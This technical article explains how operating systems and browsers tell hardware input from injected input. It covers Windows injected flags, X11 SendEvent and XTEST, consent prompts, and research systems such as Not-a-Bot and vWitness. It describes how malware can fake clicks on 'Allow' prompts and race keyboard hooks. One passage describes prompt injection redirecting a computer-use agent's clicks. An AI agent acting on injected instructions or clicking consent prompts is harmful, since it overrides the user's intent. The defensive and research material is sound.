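# Distinguishing hardware input from synthetic input in operating systems and browsers

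## How a click reaches a program, and why its origin matters

Programs receive input from keyboards, mice and touchscreens as input events, which are small records that a key was pressed, for example, or that a mouse button was pressed at a certain point on the screen. *Hardware input* is an input event that a device driver reported to the system as coming from one of these devices. Software can generate the same records without any device, and an event made this way is *synthetic input*. Synthetic input is usually called *injected* when software inserts it into the operating system's input stream, among the events from devices.

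The origin of a click matters because operating systems and browsers treat many clicks as a user's decisions. An installer gains control of a machine because someone clicked "Yes", and a video call gets access to the camera because someone clicked "Allow". A program can produce the same click without anyone having decided. But some people can use a computer only through synthetic input, and much ordinary software depends on it, so a system has to accept it from some programs for some purposes.

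### From the mouse to the page

Suppose that someone using Chrome on a Windows computer clicks a button on a web page. The mouse sends a report over its USB cable to a stack of drivers, the software through which an operating system communicates with devices. According to Microsoft's *Device Stacks for USB Keyboard, Mouse, and Joystick Devices*, the lower USB drivers create an object for each input device on a USB hub, and the driver above them creates another for each keyboard or mouse it finds there, since one piece of hardware can be both. Windows accepts a device as a mouse if it identifies itself as one in the standard format for human interface devices (HID), and an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site says the same is true over Bluetooth.

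The click then enters the system input queue, a single list for the whole machine. A system thread called the raw input thread takes events out of this queue and distributes them to the separate queues of the running programs, according to Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen in *Asynchronous input vs synchronous input, a quick introduction* (2013). The window manager, which keeps track of the windows on the screen, finds the one under the pointer. The program that owns that window collects the click from its own queue as a message.

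On Linux, according to Wayland's description of its architecture, the kernel translates the various device protocols into a common event format and passes the events to a display server. In the older X system, this server can send an event to the wrong window, because a separate program, the compositor, controls where windows appear on screen and may have shrunk or rotated them. Wayland removes this problem by making the compositor the display server. On macOS, the window server receives the events. Apple's *CGEventTapLocation* lists three points where a program may listen for events: where device events enter the window server, where events enter a user's login session, and where the system has already annotated them for a particular application. Events from remote control software enter at the login session, one stage later than mouse events.

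When a browser receives a click, it routes the click internally. *The Life of an Input Event in Desktop Chrome UI*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes how Chrome does this. Chrome converts the operating system's event into its own format, which is the same on every platform. Chrome's interface code handles clicks on the toolbar, while clicks on the page go to Blink, the engine that displays web pages. A few keyboard shortcuts, such as Ctrl+T, never reach Blink because Chrome handles them itself.

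Chrome runs the contents of a tab in a separate process called the renderer. The main browser process has the click's location but no record of what the page shows there, so it sends the renderer only the event type and coordinates, as Chrome for Developers' *Input is coming to the Compositor* explains. The renderer looks up what it painted at that spot and runs any JavaScript attached to it. By the time the page's script receives the event object, two or three layers of software have rebuilt it, and it lacks any information those layers did not copy.

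### Where software can insert an event

A program can insert an event at almost any of these stages. Later stages usually handle it like any other event, unless some component has tagged it with its origin. The stages it skipped have no record of it, which sometimes reveals that the event is synthetic.

The lowest level at which an ordinary process can insert input is a virtual device. The Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module* describes how a process can create a virtual keyboard or mouse by writing to a special file, and then send events through it to other programs and to the kernel itself. The process normally needs administrator rights to do this. The documentation's sample code declares a USB device named "Example device" with made-up vendor and product numbers, but a program could instead copy the name and numbers of a real mouse. Events from a virtual device are synthetic, but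 they arrive through the same channel as hardware input, so a program that receives them has little information to distinguish the two.

The Windows function SendInput adds input slightly higher up. In *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), Chen calls it a "backdoor" into the channel through which device drivers report input to the window manager. SendInput does not choose which window receives the input, since that happens later. A program passes it a list of events, such as the two presses and two releases that make up Windows+D, and Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* states that no keystroke from the user or another program will come between them. The events then travel through the input system as hardware input does, but Windows attaches a flag that lets other software detect them, as Chen notes in *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*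 (2025).

Apple's *Quartz Event Services* offers much the same on macOS, and more. A program can post new events, and it can observe or alter events on their way to other programs. It can also suppress input from the real keyboard and mouse for a short interval after it posts an event. An altered event is hard to classify as either hardware or synthetic, because a device produced it but a program then changed it.

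A cruder method on Windows bypasses the input system. The program posts a message directly to another program saying that the user has pressed a key. Chen compares this to a prank call, which works as long as the person who answers believes it. In *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient* (2011), he answers a question from someone whose test program sent characters to Notepad this way. The screen saver still came on after its one-minute timeout, because the input system had received no input. The receiving program can also detect the fake by checking whether the key is actually down.

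Synthetic input can also originate inside the browser, from test tools or from the page's own script. Test tools can use Chrome's developer interface. Selenium's *Class DispatchMouseEventCommandSettings* documents a command that dispatches a mouse event to the page, which does not require an operating system event. Browsers label events created by page script through isTrusted, a read-only property that is true when the browser dispatched the event and false when page script did. In a discussion of the web standard, van Kesteren (2016) observed that basically everything the browser dispatches counts as trusted. The main exception is a click that script triggers by calling a button's click() function.

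isTrusted therefore covers only the last stage of a click's path, from browser to page. When a program injects a click with SendInput, Chrome receives it as a native event and dispatches it to the page as a trusted click. No JavaScript property exposes the Windows flag that marks injected input.

### Three questions about one event

People who ask whether a click was "real" may want to know any of these things:

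- Did a device produce the event?
- Which program produced it, if one did?
- Did a person intend it?

Most key presses come from a physical keyboard and are intended by a person, so it is easy to confuse the question of where a key press came from with the question of whether someone meant it. The answers can differ for someone who cannot use a physical keyboard. Windows includes an on-screen keyboard for such users, and Somerset Council, a local authority in England, lists eye control and switch devices among the ways to operate it. With eye control, a person looks at the letter H until the software accepts the choice, and the on-screen keyboard generates a press of the H key. The person intended that key press as much as any typist would, though no physical keyboard produced it. A system that discarded all synthetic input to be sure of human intention would discard this person's input too.

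| Event | Did a device produce it? | Which program produced it? | Did a person intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person looks at a letter on an on-screen keyboard | No keyboard did | The on-screen keyboard | Yes |
| A technician clicks through a remote desktop | A mouse on another computer | The remote desktop software | Yes, but not the person at this computer |
| A USB gadget presents itself as a keyboard and types a stored script | Yes | None on this computer | Only whoever loaded the script |
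| Malware injects a click on "Allow" | No | The malware | Not the user |

A USB gadget can send keystrokes that the user never typed, and they count as hardware input by any test the operating system can apply. Checking that input came from hardware therefore doesn't establish that it came from the user.

Operating systems are best placed to tell whether input came from a physical device, since they run the drivers. They provide less complete information about which program produced it. The Windows flag, for example, shows that software injected a key press but doesn't identify the software. Operating systems can only infer what the user intended. The research paper *User-Driven Access Control* proposes to improve this inference by tying permission to a specific act. The operating system supplies a special button for, say, the camera, and applications embed it in their own windows. A user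 who clicks the button grants that application access to the camera and nothing else. The scheme needs a button that the application cannot hide or repaint. It also needs an authentic click, so inferring the user's intention still depends on knowing whether the click came from a device.

### Mark, refusal and injection permission

The protections in use fall into three kinds. One is a *mark*, which is information attached to an event about its origin. For example, Windows flags injected input, and NVDA, a free screen reader for blind users, reads that flag. A 2026 change to NVDA, *Pass the injected flag to the decide_handleRawKey extension point*, also passes the flag to extensions that can block a key press. A mark doesn't block input by itself, so it has no effect if the receiving software ignores it.

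A *refusal* is a rule that makes a component discard synthetic input. For example, Chen mentions a Windows setting that controls whether input from SendInput resets the screen saver's timer. With that input blocked, a script that moves the pointer will not stop the screen saver from starting. A refusal is only as reliable as the mark or other record the component uses to identify an event's origin.

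An *injection permission* is a right that a program needs to generate input for other programs. Until Windows Vista, any process on a user's desktop could control the windows of any other (Google Project Zero, 2026). Windows now gives each process an integrity level, roughly a grade of trust, and a program can use the SendInput function to send input only to programs at its own level or below. An ordinary program therefore cannot send keystrokes to one that runs with administrator rights. When Windows blocks an attempt for this reason, neither the function's return value nor its error code indicates the cause.

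### Why the program that asks must not be able to answer

A *consent prompt* is a dialog in which the system or an application asks the user to allow an action. It is useful only if someone other than the requesting program answers it. Suppose a program requests access to the microphone, and the system shows a dialog with the buttons "Allow" and "Don't Allow". If the program can inject input, it can wait for the dialog to open, locate "Allow", and click it, perhaps while the user is away. The prompt then gives the user no more protection than if the system had granted the request without asking. This is arguably worse than having no prompt, because there is now a false record that the user agreed.

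Windows guards against this when a program requests administrator rights. By default, Microsoft puts the prompt on the secure desktop, a separate screen that only Windows processes can access. Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on this setting gives the purpose as protection against spoofing of both input and output. Output matters because a program that cannot click the button might still paint a different question over the dialog and let the user do the clicking. (macOS took another route and made its privacy prompts refuse synthetic clicks.)

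The separation causes a problem for people who write their own remote support tools. When the prompt appears, their software can't show or click it, so somebody has to walk over to the other machine.

### Who generates input for good reasons

Assistive technology has shaped these systems more than any other use. Apple designed its facility for intercepting events to support Section 508, the American law on accessible technology in federal agencies. Apple's example is a program for a person with a language impairment. It collects keystrokes, checks them against a dictionary, reads each finished word aloud, and passes the keys to the application only if the user accepts the word. On Windows, speech and handwriting recognition can deliver text as though it came from a keyboard, according to Microsoft's *INPUT structure (winuser.h)*.

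Such programs also need exemptions. An accessibility tool running at the ordinary integrity level could not operate an administrator's program for its user, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on accessibility applications describes a right to bypass the barrier. Anything that can bypass a barrier is of interest to attackers as well. Some assistive software generates no keystrokes at all. It presses a button through the system's accessibility interface, and the browser, which has no web event to match, usually makes one up, as a contributor to the web accessibility guidelines points out in *Does 2.5.6 Concurrent Input Mechanisms apply to platform accessibility APIs?*

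Remote desktop software reproduces on one computer what a person does on another. Macro tools replay a sequence of keys or remap one key to another, and some password managers type the password into the form. Test automation clicks through a program or website to check that it still works. WebDriver, a specification from the W3C, the main standards body for the web, defines how programs can control a browser remotely. The W3C announced it in 2018 as a way for programs to imitate a real person using a browser. TinyFish, a vendor of web automation, remarks in its newsletter that this description would now fit an AI agent.

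A *computer-use agent* is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen or page and generating clicks and keystrokes, so all of its input is synthetic. *Prompt injection* means placing text or images where an AI system will read them, to make it follow an attacker's instructions. After a successful injection, the agent's clicks still come from the same program by the same route, but the intention behind them has changed.

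## X11 and Windows begin to mark injected input, 1987 to 2007

X11, the window system of most Unix workstations and later of many Linux machines, has marked one kind of synthetic input since 1987. In X, a server program controls the screen, keyboard and mouse, and applications connect to it as clients, sometimes from other computers. *X Window System Protocol, Version 11* (Scheifler, 1987) specifies that the server keeps a list of computers from which clients may connect. The server does little to isolate connected clients from one another, and a client can send events to other clients' windows.

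An X11 client can send an event to a window with a request called SendEvent. The client writes out a complete event, such as a press of the Return key, and either names the window that should receive it or asks for whichever window has the pointer or the keyboard focus. The server checks that it knows the event code, because it may have to reorder the bytes for the recipient's machine. It checks nothing else, so the sender can invent the time of the key press, the position of the pointer and the state of the Shift key. The server always marks the event by setting the top bit of its event code.

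In X11, a key press has the code 2, which is 00000010 in binary. If it was sent through SendEvent, the highest bit is set and the code arrives as 10000010, or 130. C programs see this bit as a field called send_event. According to the manual page that Debian distributes for the function, the server always sets this field to "True", whatever value the sender put there.

The bit shows which request produced the event, but not which client made the request. Scheifler wrote that the protocol was meant "to provide mechanism, not policy", and each application has to decide what to do with a marked event.

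xterm, the standard terminal program for X, discards marked events unless the user changes a setting. It has good reason to be strict, since anything typed into a terminal can become a command that runs with the user's authority, possibly on another machine where the user has logged in. The xterm manual warned that accepting such events would create "a very large security hole". Weimer (2005), in *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol*, pointed out that another program could change the setting. Editres is a protocol for adjusting a running application from outside, and xterm supports it because of the toolkit underneath. Any Editres client could switch on the option to accept marked events, send xterm some synthetic key presses and take over the terminal. Weimer nevertheless thought the hole a minor one, and asked only for a correction to the documentation.

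The same setting also blocked harmless input. In 2004 a user configured the window manager Sawfish to generate key presses, which worked in the Mozilla browser but not in xterm. Another user suggested switching on "Allow SendEvents" in xterm's menu, and that solved the problem. Mellor (2004) then warned the mailing list that the option was off by default for security reasons. Another terminal, gnome-terminal, appears to accept generated input by default, according to the Arch Linux version of the manual for xdotool, a command-line tool that generates input.

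### XTEST input arrives without the mark

X has a second way to generate input, which bypasses all of this. *XTEST Extension Protocol*, by Kieron Drake of UniSoft, specifies an extension for testing X servers without a person at the keyboard. The test program requests a key press, a button press or a pointer movement, optionally with a delay in milliseconds, but does not name a window. The server processes the request "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred", including working out where to send the event.

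XTEST produces an ordinary event, with the top bit off. Drake's specification doesn't mention send_event, but X developers treat the absence of the mark as a known property. When someone on the X.Org mailing list wanted to use the send_event field, Thibault (2008), in *xtest*, advised switching from XTEST to SendEvent. According to its manual, xdotool uses SendEvent only when the user names a particular window, and uses XTEST for everything else because many programs reject SendEvent events. Drake notes that the server might leave simulated pointer movements out of its motion history, but this possible trace is too uncertain to build a check on and would not help detect simulated key presses.

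This design suits a testing tool, because a test of key handling would be of little use if the server treated test keys differently. But it means xterm's default setting stops only programs that use SendEvent. A hostile client can use another standard request in Scheifler's protocol to give the terminal the keyboard focus, then send key presses through XTEST. Weimer's judgement is therefore easy to defend, since a client that could exploit Editres on a server with XTEST usually didn't need to.

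On-screen keyboards had to choose between SendEvent and XTEST. T. Sato explains the choice for the X keyboard xvkbd in *Sending Key Events* (2001). With SendEvent, xvkbd could type into a chosen window, but some programs ignored the keys because they were marked as synthetic. XTEST keys were unmarked, so programs received them as if from a real keyboard, but they went wherever a real key press would go. On some desktops that is the window under the pointer, which is the on-screen keyboard itself when someone is clicking its keys. xvkbd therefore moves the pointer to the target window, simulates the key press and moves the pointer back, which Sato concedes may not always work.

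### Windows marks the other route

Windows also offers two ways to fake a key press. A program can post a message straight to a window, as in the earlier Notepad example, or inject the key press with SendInput. Windows marks only the key press injected with SendInput, whereas X marks events sent to a window and leaves device-like events unmarked.

| Method | Does the sender choose the window? | Mark |
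|---|---|---|
| X11 SendEvent | Yes | Top bit of the event code |
| X11 XTEST | No | None |
| Windows posted message | Yes | None |
| Windows SendInput | No | Injected flag |

*Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* (Langweg and Kristiansen, 2006) examines how a Windows program can check where a keyboard message came from. The program cannot tell from the message alone whether the operating system or another program put it in the queue. It can, however, call GetAsyncKeyState to check whether the key is actually down, or use DirectInput, part of Microsoft's toolkit for games, which reads input before Windows turns it into messages. A message posted by another program does not affect either result.

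SendInput defeats both checks because it places its events in the raw input queue, which GetAsyncKeyState and DirectInput read. After a program injects a press of the A key, Windows records the key as down, even if no one has touched the keyboard. Programs can detect this kind of input only if Windows marks it.

### Reading the injected flag

Microsoft introduced the mark in 1997 with Service Pack 3 for Windows NT 4.0. The update added a record for each type of *low-level hook*, a callback that receives keyboard or mouse input before Windows assigns it to a window. *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT*, the original documentation for the keyboard record, lists fields for the key, its hardware scan code, the time, flags and extra information. Bit 4 of the flags is 1 if software injected the event. *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT* lists bit 0 as the equivalent for the mouse. Microsoft reserved bit 1 in both records for later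 use.

Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* now defines bit 1 as showing that a process at a lower integrity level injected the event, and *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* gives it the same meaning for the mouse. Microsoft doesn't specify what the level is lower than, but presumably it means the level of the program that installed the hook. The bit can hardly be older than Windows Vista, which introduced integrity levels and went on general sale in January 2007.

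Suppose a keyboard hook receives an event with the flags 0x93, which is 10010011 in binary, with bit 0 on the right.

| Bit | Hexadecimal value | Here | Meaning when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x01 | 1 | The key is an extended key, such as an arrow key |
| 1 | 0x02 | 1 | A process at a lower integrity level injected the event |
| 4 | 0x10 | 1 | Software injected the event |
| 5 | 0x20 | 0 | The Alt key is down |
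| 7 | 0x80 | 1 | The event is a release, not a press |

A less trusted program has therefore injected the release of an extended key. The value would be 0x91 if an equally trusted program had injected the release, and 0x81 if the release had come from a physical keyboard. The value 0x83 should never occur, because Windows always sets bit 4 when it sets bit 1.

To test for injected keyboard input, a program takes the bitwise AND of the flags and 0x10 and checks whether the result is nonzero. For mouse input, it uses 0x01 instead. A keyboard filter that used 0x01 by mistake would discard arrow keys from a real keyboard and accept injected letters.

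A program that calls keybd_event, an older function for injecting keys, can also label its input by putting a value in the extra information field for other software to recognise. This helps only with programs written to label their input.

Keyboard drivers have a similar field, so in principle a driver could label hardware input and leave everything else unlabelled. In OSR's *Keyboard Filter Driver. Identify 'injected' input?* (2016), a developer asked how to distinguish hardware input from injected input inside a driver. Someone replied that the driver's information ought to travel up through the window manager with the event, but that nobody used the feature or verified that every layer passed the information on.

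Microsoft classified some synthetic input differently on Windows CE, its system for small devices, than on desktop Windows. A Windows CE program could look up the source of a keyboard message. According to Microsoft's *GetMessageSource (Windows CE 5.0)*, the source was "hardware" for input from the keyboard driver or from any program that called keybd_event, and "software" only for posted messages. Desktop Windows treats input from keybd_event as injected. A program that checks a mark therefore needs to know which methods of generating input the mark covers, because input marked "hardware" may come from a program.

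### Who can read the flag

An ordinary Windows keyboard message contains the key, a repeat count and a few bits about the key's state, but no bit for the input's origin. A program has to install a low-level hook to read the injected flag.

Unlike most hooks, a low-level hook cannot run inside the program that is about to receive the event. Chen explains in *Why aren’t low-level hooks injected?* (2005) that Windows calls the hook as input arrives, before choosing a window, so there is no receiving program yet. Windows instead switches to the program that installed the hook, runs the callback there and then switches back. It does this for every key press, whichever program the user is typing into. Chen calls low-level hooks "very expensive" and advises programmers to remove them when they aren't needed.

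Because the hook receives events early, it can also block them. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc function*, a hook that returns a nonzero value can keep the event from the remaining hooks and from the window. A few lines of code can discard all injected keys on a desktop. Similarly short code could also record everything the user types, which Langweg and Kristiansen list among the drawbacks of relying on hooks.

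The user's typing waits while a hook runs, so Windows sets a time limit. The limit is a registry setting, and from version 1709 of Windows 10 it cannot exceed one second. If a hook takes longer, Windows passes the event to the next hook. Since Windows 7 it also removes the slow hook, and Microsoft states that the program has no way to know this has happened. A filter for injected input that runs too slowly therefore lets through the event it was checking and, once removed, all later ones, without an error message.

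Microsoft advises programmers to run the hook on a dedicated thread that passes any work to another thread and returns immediately. This suits a program that only records input. A filter has to decide before it returns, but testing one bit takes almost no time, so the danger arises mainly when the program is busy or the computer is under heavy load.

For most purposes Microsoft recommends another facility, Raw Input, which has been available since Windows XP. A program registers for the devices it wants to follow and then receives a message for each event. Microsoft's *WM_INPUT message* documents a code that comes with each message, whose two values indicate only whether the program was in the foreground when the input occurred. A program that uses Raw Input therefore loses the injected flag, and it also loses the ability to block events, because the reports arrive asynchronously.

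Windows 8 provided a more direct method. While handling an input message, a program can call GetCurrentInputMessageSource to get a record of the device type and the message's origin. Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_SOURCE structure (winuser.h)* lists separate origin values for hardware and injected input. Microsoft notes that the device type is unavailable if another program sent the message with SendMessage, a relative of PostMessage. This method uses no hook, so the program has no time limit to meet and no chain of other programs' hooks to deal with.

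Microsoft presents the feature as a way for applications to adapt to the user's type of input, for example by showing larger buttons to someone using a finger. It was not primarily a security measure, and it was not yet available to programmers in the 2000s, who had only the hook.

### A trusted path for online banking

Langweg and Kristiansen tried to use the flag to defend against malware. They were concerned with online banking, electronic signatures and voting, where encryption protects the connection but the user's own computer may be infected. They wanted a *trusted path*, a channel between a person and a program that other software can neither read nor imitate. Some South Korean banks were already using downloadable tools to stop malware from recording customers' keystrokes.

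The two researchers built an ActiveX control, a small program that Internet Explorer downloads from a website, for Windows 2000 and XP. The control needed no administrator rights, and they assumed the malware had none.

Langweg and Kristiansen's control detected forged input in two ways. It checked for posted messages by comparing them with DirectInput or GetAsyncKeyState, and it caught SendInput by installing a low-level keyboard hook and discarding any event with the injected flag. But malware can also install such a hook, clear the flag and pass the altered event on. Because Windows calls the newest hook first, they proposed renewing the control's hook continually, for example every 100 milliseconds, so that it would see each event before another hook had altered it.

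This is the weakest part of the design, because malware can renew its hook too. If it did so every 10 milliseconds, the control would stay in front for only about 5 milliseconds on average before the malware overtook it, or about 5% of a 100-millisecond cycle.

The malware may need to install its hook only once. It can then immediately inject a whole series of key presses with a single call to SendInput, and a short series will often finish before the control next renews its hook. The malware also doesn't have to alter the flag. Microsoft warns that if one hook fails to pass an event along, the other hooks may never receive it. A malicious hook can use this to hide its own program's input from the control while Windows still delivers that input to the window.

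Some types of hook also let an attacker run code inside other programs. Disabling hooks for the whole session would have been safer, but Langweg and Kristiansen's control could then no longer have read the injected flag.

They evidently did not trust the flag alone, since their design ends with a different kind of check. It goes like this:

1. The control sends the bank's server whatever input it has collected, including any that malware may have simulated.
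2. The server returns the details of the transaction together with a random value.
3. The control displays both on the full screen, using graphics functions that keep other programs from drawing there. It adds an animation that the customer chose or received at registration, which malware should not be able to reproduce.
4. The customer checks the details, finds the code for that random value on a list from the bank and types it in.

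Malware can simulate the customer's typing, but it doesn't have the list. Langweg and Kristiansen accept that they cannot prevent simulated input and claim only to prevent it from affecting the transaction. They rely on an earlier result that trusted output plus a single bit of trusted input is equivalent to trusted input. If a person can trust what the screen shows, one reliable "yes" is enough to approve it.

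The reasoning is more reliable than the hook because it doesn't depend on whether the code comes from a physical keyboard. But it requires the customer to read the details and notice if the animation is missing, and the list must stay secret. Malware can still block the transaction, as Langweg and Kristiansen acknowledge. They also suggest adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which they assume malware could not solve.

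With the code in place, the injected flag adds little. It might stop a crude attack a step earlier, but the code would still stop an attack that gets past the flag. The paper is therefore better evidence that a transaction can be made safe without identifying the source of the input than that the flag can make it safe.

Langweg and Kristiansen also examined test versions of Vista, which would stop programs from sending input to windows at a higher integrity level. This could have protected their control if it ran at a high level, but that might have required administrator rights, which they wanted to avoid. Internet Explorer 7's protected mode instead ran the browser at a low level, so a control inside it would have a lower integrity level than malware the user had started normally.

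### What else a filter discards

Windows sets the injected flag on input from on-screen keyboards and some remote support tools as well as malware, so a filter that discards flagged input also discards input from these tools. Langweg and Kristiansen explain that many small helper programs simulate input because only some applications offer an interface through which other programs can control them, and simulated keys are a quick substitute.

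A bank customer who types by eye control could therefore find that the bank's window doesn't respond to their typing. The full-screen display would probably cause trouble too, because an on-screen keyboard needs space on the screen. The customer probably wouldn't see an explanation either. On X, the xdotool manual says that when keystrokes sent to a chosen window have no effect, the application is probably ignoring them, and calls this "fairly common".

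The same filter would accept every key press from a USB gadget disguised as a keyboard.

Bit 1 allows a milder rule, under which a program discards only events that came from a lower integrity level. The program would reject input from a hijacked browser running in protected mode but still accept input from an on-screen keyboard at its own level or above. But malware that the user has started usually runs at the same level as the user's other programs, so the rule lets its input through too. An on-screen keyboard could identify itself with a number in the extra information field, but malware could copy the number.

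## Proving that a person typed, 2005 to 2026

The Windows injected flag applies to a single input event and is gone once a program has handled that event. From 2005 on, several research groups used the difference between hardware and synthetic input to check whether a person had touched the keyboard or mouse just before the computer did something, such as send an email. Malware running in the background usually acts without any such input just beforehand.

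In *BINDER* (2005), Cui, Katz and Tan describe a program that looks for network connections that no user activity can explain. It records when each process receives user input, when data arrives for it from the network and when it opens a connection. A new connection is normal if at least one of these delays is short enough:

- the time since the process last received user input or data, normally a matter of seconds
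- the time since its parent, the process that started it, last received either one before starting it, also seconds
- the time since it last connected to the same host, which can be minutes

Browsers get a looser rule, under which input to any process can explain a connection, because clicking a link in an email program makes the browser connect. A whitelist covers system services and automatic updates.

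Suppose spyware has installed itself and the user restarts the computer. The operating system starts the spyware in the background, so neither the spyware nor its parent process has received any input, and the spyware has not connected to anything yet. None of the three delays exists, so BINDER reports the spyware's first connection. Cui and colleagues conclude that BINDER is guaranteed to detect worms, spyware and adware after a restart.

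This guarantee holds only if the malware runs as its own process. Malware that can insert code into a running browser can use the browser's recent clicks as an explanation for its activity, and according to the paper, the operating systems of the time might not prevent this. Malware can also create an explanation by faking user input through system functions, which BINDER would then have to monitor, or by continuing to receive data from an accomplice's server, since BINDER also accepts arriving data as an explanation.

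In early tests, BINDER raised about one false alarm a week. Cui, Katz and Tan report in *Design and Implementation of an Extrusion-based Break-In Detector for Personal Computers* that BINDER later found real spyware on computers in daily use and email worms on a test system.

### A signature for recent input

BINDER can warn the owner of an infected computer, but it does not help the mail server that receives the spam. The server could not trust a report from that computer, since the malware might have written it. *Not-a-Bot* (2009), by Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a way to attach trustworthy evidence of human activity to an email or web request.

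The evidence comes from a small program called the attester, which runs outside the user's operating system. The prototype uses the Xen hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath operating systems and keeps them apart. The keyboard and mouse drivers are on the trusted side with the attester, and the user's ordinary system runs as an untrusted guest. The attester has fewer than 500 lines of code, and all the trusted software has about 30,000.

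An email with an attestation goes through these steps:

1. When the computer starts, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) measures the attester and the software that started before it. The chip releases the attester's private signing key only if the measurements match those from installation, so an altered attester cannot sign anything.
2. The user clicks "Send", and the mail program gives the attester a hash of the whole message, including the addresses. A hash is a short value that changes if the message changes.
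3. The attester checks how long ago it last saw a key press or mouse click. If the delay exceeds the limit for that application, it refuses.
4. Otherwise it signs the hash and returns the attestation, which the mail program attaches to the message.
5. The mail server checks the signature, computes the hash again from the message it received and confirms that nobody has used the attestation before.

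Gummadi and colleagues write the attestation as ⟨d, n, δm, δk, σ, C⟩. Here d is the hash, n is a number that prevents reuse, and δm and δk are the delays since the last mouse click and key press. The signature σ covers these four values, and the certificate C shows that a genuine attester holds the signing key. Web requests use a variant that has a fixed limit of one second and leaves out the two delays, so that websites cannot use them to follow the user's activity. The signatures are also anonymous, showing only that some valid attester made them.

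The researchers considered two ways to get better evidence. The attester could take over the screen and ask whether the user meant to send the email, but people find such prompts annoying and learn to click "OK" without reading. It could also compare the message with the user's recent typing, but this would have made the attester far more complicated, because people switch windows, delete words and paste text.

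The time limit is simpler but cruder, since the attester detects that someone typed but not why. Malware can wait until the user types a word in a document and then request an attestation for a spam message. The researchers accept this and limit the damage by spacing attestations for email at least one second apart. An hour of uninterrupted typing would give the malware at most 3,600 attestations, and far fewer in practice because people pause. Spam programs of the time sent tens of thousands of messages in a few hours.

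To estimate the effect, the researchers took a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel. They combined these with recorded spam, traffic surges that stood in for attacks on web servers, and fraudulent clicks on advertisements. They assumed that malware would hold back its requests until the user was active and then obtain every attestation it could.

| Abuse | What the server does | Reduction in the worst case |
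|---|---|---|
| Spam that gets past the filter | Filters strictly, but accepts suspicious messages that have an attestation | More than 92% |
| Requests meant to overload a website | Serves requests with an attestation first | More than 89% |
| Fraudulent clicks on advertisements | Ignores clicks without an attestation | More than 87% |

In these simulations no legitimate email, web request or click was lost. On average, 5.8% of the overload requests still got priority and 7.1% of the fraudulent clicks still counted.

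The spam figure depends on how many people install the system. Much of the reduction comes from lowering the spam filter's threshold from its usual 5 to −2. At −2, the filter alone would discard a lot of valid email. Attestations prevent this, but only for senders who have an attester. Gummadi and colleagues therefore suggest that an internet provider could require attestations from its own customers. For everyone else, a receiving server could count an attestation in the message's favour.

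When a script sends email, such as a nightly report, there is no key press to use as evidence. The user can instead press Ctrl+Alt+F4 and enter how many attestations to approve in advance. The attester stores them until the script requests them. Malware can steal them by impersonating the script, though the user will later notice that some are missing.

A server that relies on Not-a-Bot has to trust the TPM, the hypervisor, the attester, and the input devices and their drivers, but not the user's operating system. The design also assumes that users will not attack their own machines, for example by building special input hardware.

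### Checking what the user saw

A request may not match what the user intended, even if it follows a key press and comes from the program the user was typing in. In *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests* (2020), Shuang, Wong and Lie give the example of Alice, who types 100 to transfer 100 dollars. Malware hides the last zero, so she sees 10 and adds another zero. The screen now shows 100, but the computer holds 1000. Alice pressed every key herself, on a real keyboard, seconds before she sent the request, so an attestation for it would be valid.

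The 2020 paper describes VInt, a system that checks both the screen and the keyboard. It runs in a separate virtual machine under Xen, out of reach of malware in the user's operating system. The hypervisor can intercept input events before that operating system receives them, so VInt can confirm that a device produced them. VInt also takes repeated screenshots, compares the text and images with what the website should show, and uses character recognition to read what the user entered. It approves a request only if the request matches the values on the screen. In Alice's case, the screen shows 100 but the request contains 1000, so VInt rejects the request. In a test on 119 web pages, VInt was 98.2% accurate.

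VInt relies on the user to notice and correct a wrong value on the screen. If malware adds a digit and the screen shows it, VInt cannot detect that the user didn't intend it.

*vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) develops the screen check further. The website sends each protected page with a specification of how the page should look, where the user enters data, and how the final request should follow from that data. vWitness, again on the trusted side of Xen, takes screenshots at random intervals of up to half a second. If the timing were predictable, malware could show the correct page for each screenshot and a false one in between. vWitness follows the text cursor and similar cues to work out what the user is entering. When the user submits the form, vWitness checks the request against this record and signs it with a key sealed by the TPM.

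vWitness uses computer vision models trained to distinguish tampering from the slight differences in how a page looks on different computers. Fonts, drivers and display settings cause these differences, which would make a simple comparison of pixels fail. On real web pages, vWitness reached 99.97% accuracy and added 197 milliseconds to an average session when it could use a graphics processor. It cannot check file uploads and doesn't support pages with videos or unpredictable advertisements.

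The website has to trust the hypervisor and the virtual machine that holds vWitness, and the computer must be free of malware when someone installs them. The user has to trust the website, because vWitness will certify a form even if it is dishonest. Screenshots can't show whether the text in a field came from a hardware device or a program, because it looks the same either way. VInt addresses this by checking hardware events.

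### Two records of one key press

*Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) addresses a different dispute, in which a writer wants to show that they typed a document and someone else suspects that software produced it. In Not-a-Bot, the computer's owner is the victim of the malware, but here the owner has full control of the computer and may be producing false evidence.

Witnessd records key presses at two points. One is the application level, where a program receives hardware input and also input from functions such as SendInput on Windows. The other is the USB or Bluetooth device, before the system's window software handles the input. Witnessd accepts a key press only if it appears in both records within 50 milliseconds. If a script injects the letter A, the A appears only in the application record, so Witnessd rejects it. A real key press normally appears in both within 10 milliseconds, and the longer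 limit allows for delays on a busy computer.

This method does not rely on a mark, so malware gains nothing by clearing one. Condrey states that only an attacker with control of the kernel can defeat it. That may be too optimistic on Linux, where a process with administrator rights can create a virtual keyboard through uinput. Witnessd would also have to check that the key presses came from a physical device.

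Another part of Witnessd ties the key presses to the document. After each key press it adds a delay of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, too short for the typist to notice. It calculates the delay J from a secret key S and the details of that moment:

J = 500 + (HMAC(S, details) mod 2500) microseconds

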